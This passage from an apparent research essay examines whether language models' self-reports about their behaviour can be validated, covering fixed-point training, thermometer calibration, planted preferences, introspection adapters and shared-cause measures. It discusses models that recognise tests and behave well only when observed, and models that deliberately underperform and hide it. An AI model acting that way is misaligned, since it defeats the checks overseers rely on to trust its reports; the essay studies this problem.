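Model A accurately warns that it would misbehave in real use, but it recognises the test and behaves well, so the warning looks false. Model B would also misbehave in real use, but it predicts good behaviour when asked and behaves well in the test, so the check can't distinguish it from model C, which is safe.

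A prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Suppose a model normally abandons a correct answer under pressure 40 percent of the time. A researcher asks how often it would do this, it answers "never", and the researcher then tests it in the same conversation. With that prediction in its context, the model abandons the correct answer only 10 percent of the time. The prediction is now off by 10 points instead of 40, but only because the researcher asked for it. Survey researchers call a similar problem the mere-measurement effect, in which asking people about their behaviour changes it.

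Most studies avoid this circularity by asking for the prediction in a separate conversation. That works in an experiment, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks might read its own earlier predictions.

### The fixed-point problem

The check is also no longer independent when researchers train a model on records of its own behaviour. The same weights produce the model's predictions and its behaviour, so training that improves the predictions may also change the behaviour. If it does, the model has learned to predict how it behaved before the training.

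Researchers could measure the new behaviour, train the original model on that record instead, and repeat until they find a fixed point, a record that is still accurate after the model has been trained on it. Suppose a model gives in to users 40 percent of the time, and training it to report a rate of x percent leaves it giving in 10 + x/2 percent of the time. The fixed point is then 20 percent, since a model trained to report that rate would also give in 20 percent of the time.

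| Round | Rate the model learns to report | Its actual rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Fixed point | 20% | 20% |

The rounds converge on 20 percent in this example, but they don't have to converge at all. If training to report x left a rate of 100 − 1.5x, the fixed point would be 40 percent, but a record that started at 38 would go to 43, then 35.5, then 46.75, moving further from 40 each time. Even when the rounds do converge, the developer wanted to know about a model that gives in 40 percent of the time, and ends up with an accurate report from a different model that gives in 20 percent of the time.

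Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this on four models, with a bias towards answering "yes" as the behaviour. They asked questions about traits, worded so that the answer that meant having the trait was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". A model has a bias of 20 points if it gives that answer 70 percent of the time when it is "yes" and 50 percent of the time when it is "no". The table shows how well the models' predictions of this bias correlated with their behaviour on 40 categories of question not used in training.

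| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Size of the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their bias better, but their bias also changed. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, which changed most, partly describes how it behaved before training. On the most natural reading of their figures, this is truer of Qwen, whose predictions match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better, even though its training labels came from its old behaviour.

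Training can also improve the match between a model's self-reports and its behaviour by making it behave more like other models. After training, Llama's self-reports about how it treats different demographic groups correlated better with its decisions, by 0.22. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Llama's decisions better, by 0.13. That average contains nothing Llama said about itself, so more than half of the gain may have come from Llama behaving more like other models.

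The fixed-point problem isn't always serious. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on records of the models' own earlier behaviour, and found that updating the records during training made no significant difference. They used a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most behaviour unchanged.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as whether it would change its answer if a hint were removed from the prompt. The training answers always described the original model's behaviour. A penalty discouraged the model from departing from that behaviour, but its behaviour still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for verdicts on personal disputes and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty,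 the model's explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own.

Guo and colleagues also patched activations in the hint task. Patches that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too. The correlation across positions in the network was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanations had come to depend on the process that produced the answers. But all of these questions concern the effect of one cue on one response, and a developer usually wants to know how a model behaves across many situations.

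### Thermometers and introspection

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem. They wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, so that equal distances on the tube mark equal steps in temperature. To check this, they had to measure the temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists got out of this circle. They began with the sensation of hot and cold, which is good enough to rank things roughly. They then used instruments that mostly agreed with sensation to find its mistakes. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both cases.

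In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. The mercury thermometers therefore failed the test and the air thermometers passed, though passing didn't prove that the air thermometers were accurate.

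The same test applies to self-reports. If a model predicts a rate of 10 percent under one wording and 60 percent under another, at least one prediction is wrong, and we can tell without observing any behaviour. But passing the test is weaker evidence of accuracy for a model than for a thermometer. The models in Contreras's study described themselves very consistently, yet their descriptions were almost unrelated to how people rated their behaviour. Asking other models doesn't help much either, because they learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes.

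Psychologists look for measurements that don't depend on self-report. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same object. People reported turning one object around in their minds, and the time they took rose in proportion to the angle between the two objects. If they had made up this account afterwards, there would be no obvious reason for larger angles to take longer.

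Psychologists can estimate from someone's choices how much weight they give to factors such as price or size, then compare this with the weights the person states. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that the highest correlation observed in people between the estimated and stated weights is about 0.80, and that some studies found people much less accurate.

None of this gives psychologists direct access to what they can't observe. They extend their trust from checked reports to unchecked ones partly because they assume the same process produces both, but that assumption is in doubt for language models.

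### Outside predictors

The observer comparisons in the previous section test whether a self-report adds anything to what an outsider could predict. Zeng and colleagues found that, after training, a Qwen model could predict the effect of edits on Llama's answers better than Llama could. But for another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour in one of the tasks.

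An outside predictor avoids some of the problems that arise when a model predicts itself. It doesn't control the behaviour it predicts, so it can't make its predictions come true, and training it doesn't change the model it predicts. But where nobody can observe the behaviour, its accuracy is just as hard to check as that of a self-prediction. Developers who replace self-reports with forecasts based on similar models are still extrapolating, and those models may also behave differently when unobserved.

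### New kinds of situation

Researchers can at least practise extrapolating by training or checking self-reports on some kinds of question and then testing them on kinds they left out. In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can verify, in the hope that accuracy would carry over to questions they can't verify. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the field is still far from achieving this.

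Recent results support that judgment. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on one type of question about itself, it often improved on other types, but unevenly. Training only on long conversations helped two of three models with questions about single answers and made the third worse at them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals inside their own networks. The models learned to do this at new positions in the text, but not for neurons or layers left out of the training.

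If self-reports stayed accurate each time researchers tested a very different kind of situation, it would be reasonable to expect the same in the next one. But researchers can only run these tests where they can observe the model, so even a longer record of success would not test what happens when it is unobserved. Model B in the table above would pass every one of these tests.

### Planted preferences

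Researchers can also plant preferences in a model, as they planted secrets for auditors to find. Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of five features, and the training never stated these weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

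| Correlation between stated weights and weights inferred from the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain these results, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't have worked out their preferences from their earlier choices, because they couldn't see those choices.

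Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, which is that planting a preference in a model may also plant the ability to report it, without any introspection. Naphade and colleagues found a simple case of this. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with responses whose first or second word was chosen at random. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. A preference that was not planted might not come with the ability to report it.

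The more important test is on preferences that nobody planted. Plunkett and colleagues had the models make choices as they normally would for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Practice at reporting the planted preferences raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is some of the best evidence that accurate reporting can carry over. But common sense could again explain the result, since a model could use it both to choose Valjean's cereal and to guess the weights. Another model's guesses about the same choices would show how much of the 0.71 requires self-knowledge.

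Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with more worrying behaviours in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe the behaviour planted in it. They then added the adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, whose hidden behaviours were not in the adapter's training data. An AI investigator using the adapter found the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time, against 53 percent with the next-best tool they tested.

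The adapter worked less well on behaviours that the model had before the adapter's training began, which is closer to the situation with a natural behaviour. For two AuditBench behaviours, the share of answers that mentioned them fell from 22 and 26 percent to 8 and 10 percent. The share was zero without the adapter, so some of the effect did carry over. The adapter made models that deliberately underperformed admit it in 33 percent of answers, but it also made models that didn't do so falsely claim it in about 16 percent.

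### Comparing the causes of choices and reports

A self-report can match a model's behaviour by luck or because the model learned the two separately. If the same internal process causes both the report and the behaviour, the report is grounded, and we have more reason to expect it to stay accurate in new situations. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for such a shared cause.

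They repeated the experiment with planted preferences on Qwen3-32B and saved versions of the model during training. In an early version, the model's choices already followed the planted preferences (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). In a later version, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Planting a preference therefore doesn't automatically make the model report it accurately, which partly answers the worry about the earlier study.

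Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. For each pair, they trained a small set of extra weights on a new character's choices, once on top of the early version and once on top of the later one. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences faithfully. The researchers estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns using cosine similarity.

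The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the reports still depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49. An intervention supported this account. When the researchers switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task, the faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer to recover the same share of the effect on the other task.

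Using this measure doesn't require reading the reports, so it could in principle apply to claims that nobody can check. However, the researchers first sorted the models by behaviour, calling them faithful if their reports correlated above 0.9 with their choices and unfaithful if the correlation was below 0.3. The measure's credibility therefore depends on the kind of check it is meant to replace, and the circularity remains unless the measure also works on models and behaviours that nobody sorted in advance. Atkinson and colleagues accept that validating any internal measure requires knowing the truth in some cases.

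The evidence for this kind of transfer is thin so far. All 32 faithful models were built on one version of Qwen and all 32 unfaithful ones on another, so the measure could reflect some other difference between the two versions. A comparison of 100 characters within the early version avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38). The scores also overlap too much to judge a single model. A faithful model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average unfaithful one.

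The measure is also hard to use in situations that nobody can test. To find out what causes a choice, researchers have to run the model while it makes that choice. If they can't stage the situation, they can only show that choices and reports share a cause in other situations, and hope that the same is true in this one.

### Circularity in white-box evidence

Richens and colleagues warn of another way that white-box evidence can be circular. To show that a network contains a model of the world, researchers often edit its representation of some fact and check that it acts as if the fact had changed, as they did with the Othello board. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that responds competently to enough changes of this kind must have a causal model of its world. Assuming that the agent will respond competently therefore assumes that it has such a model, which is what the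 researchers wanted to show.

The warning has less force when researchers observe the competent response instead of assuming it. Othello-GPT's moves could have failed to fit the board with the edited discs. The danger is greater if researchers treat every failed edit as a sign that they edited the wrong thing and keep trying until one works, because then no result could count against the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model.

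The test for a shared cause could also become circular. Some of the faithful models had low similarity scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models may be reporting correctly through a process unconnected with their choices. That may be right, but if researchers explain away every mismatch between score and behaviour, they can no longer use behaviour to test the score.
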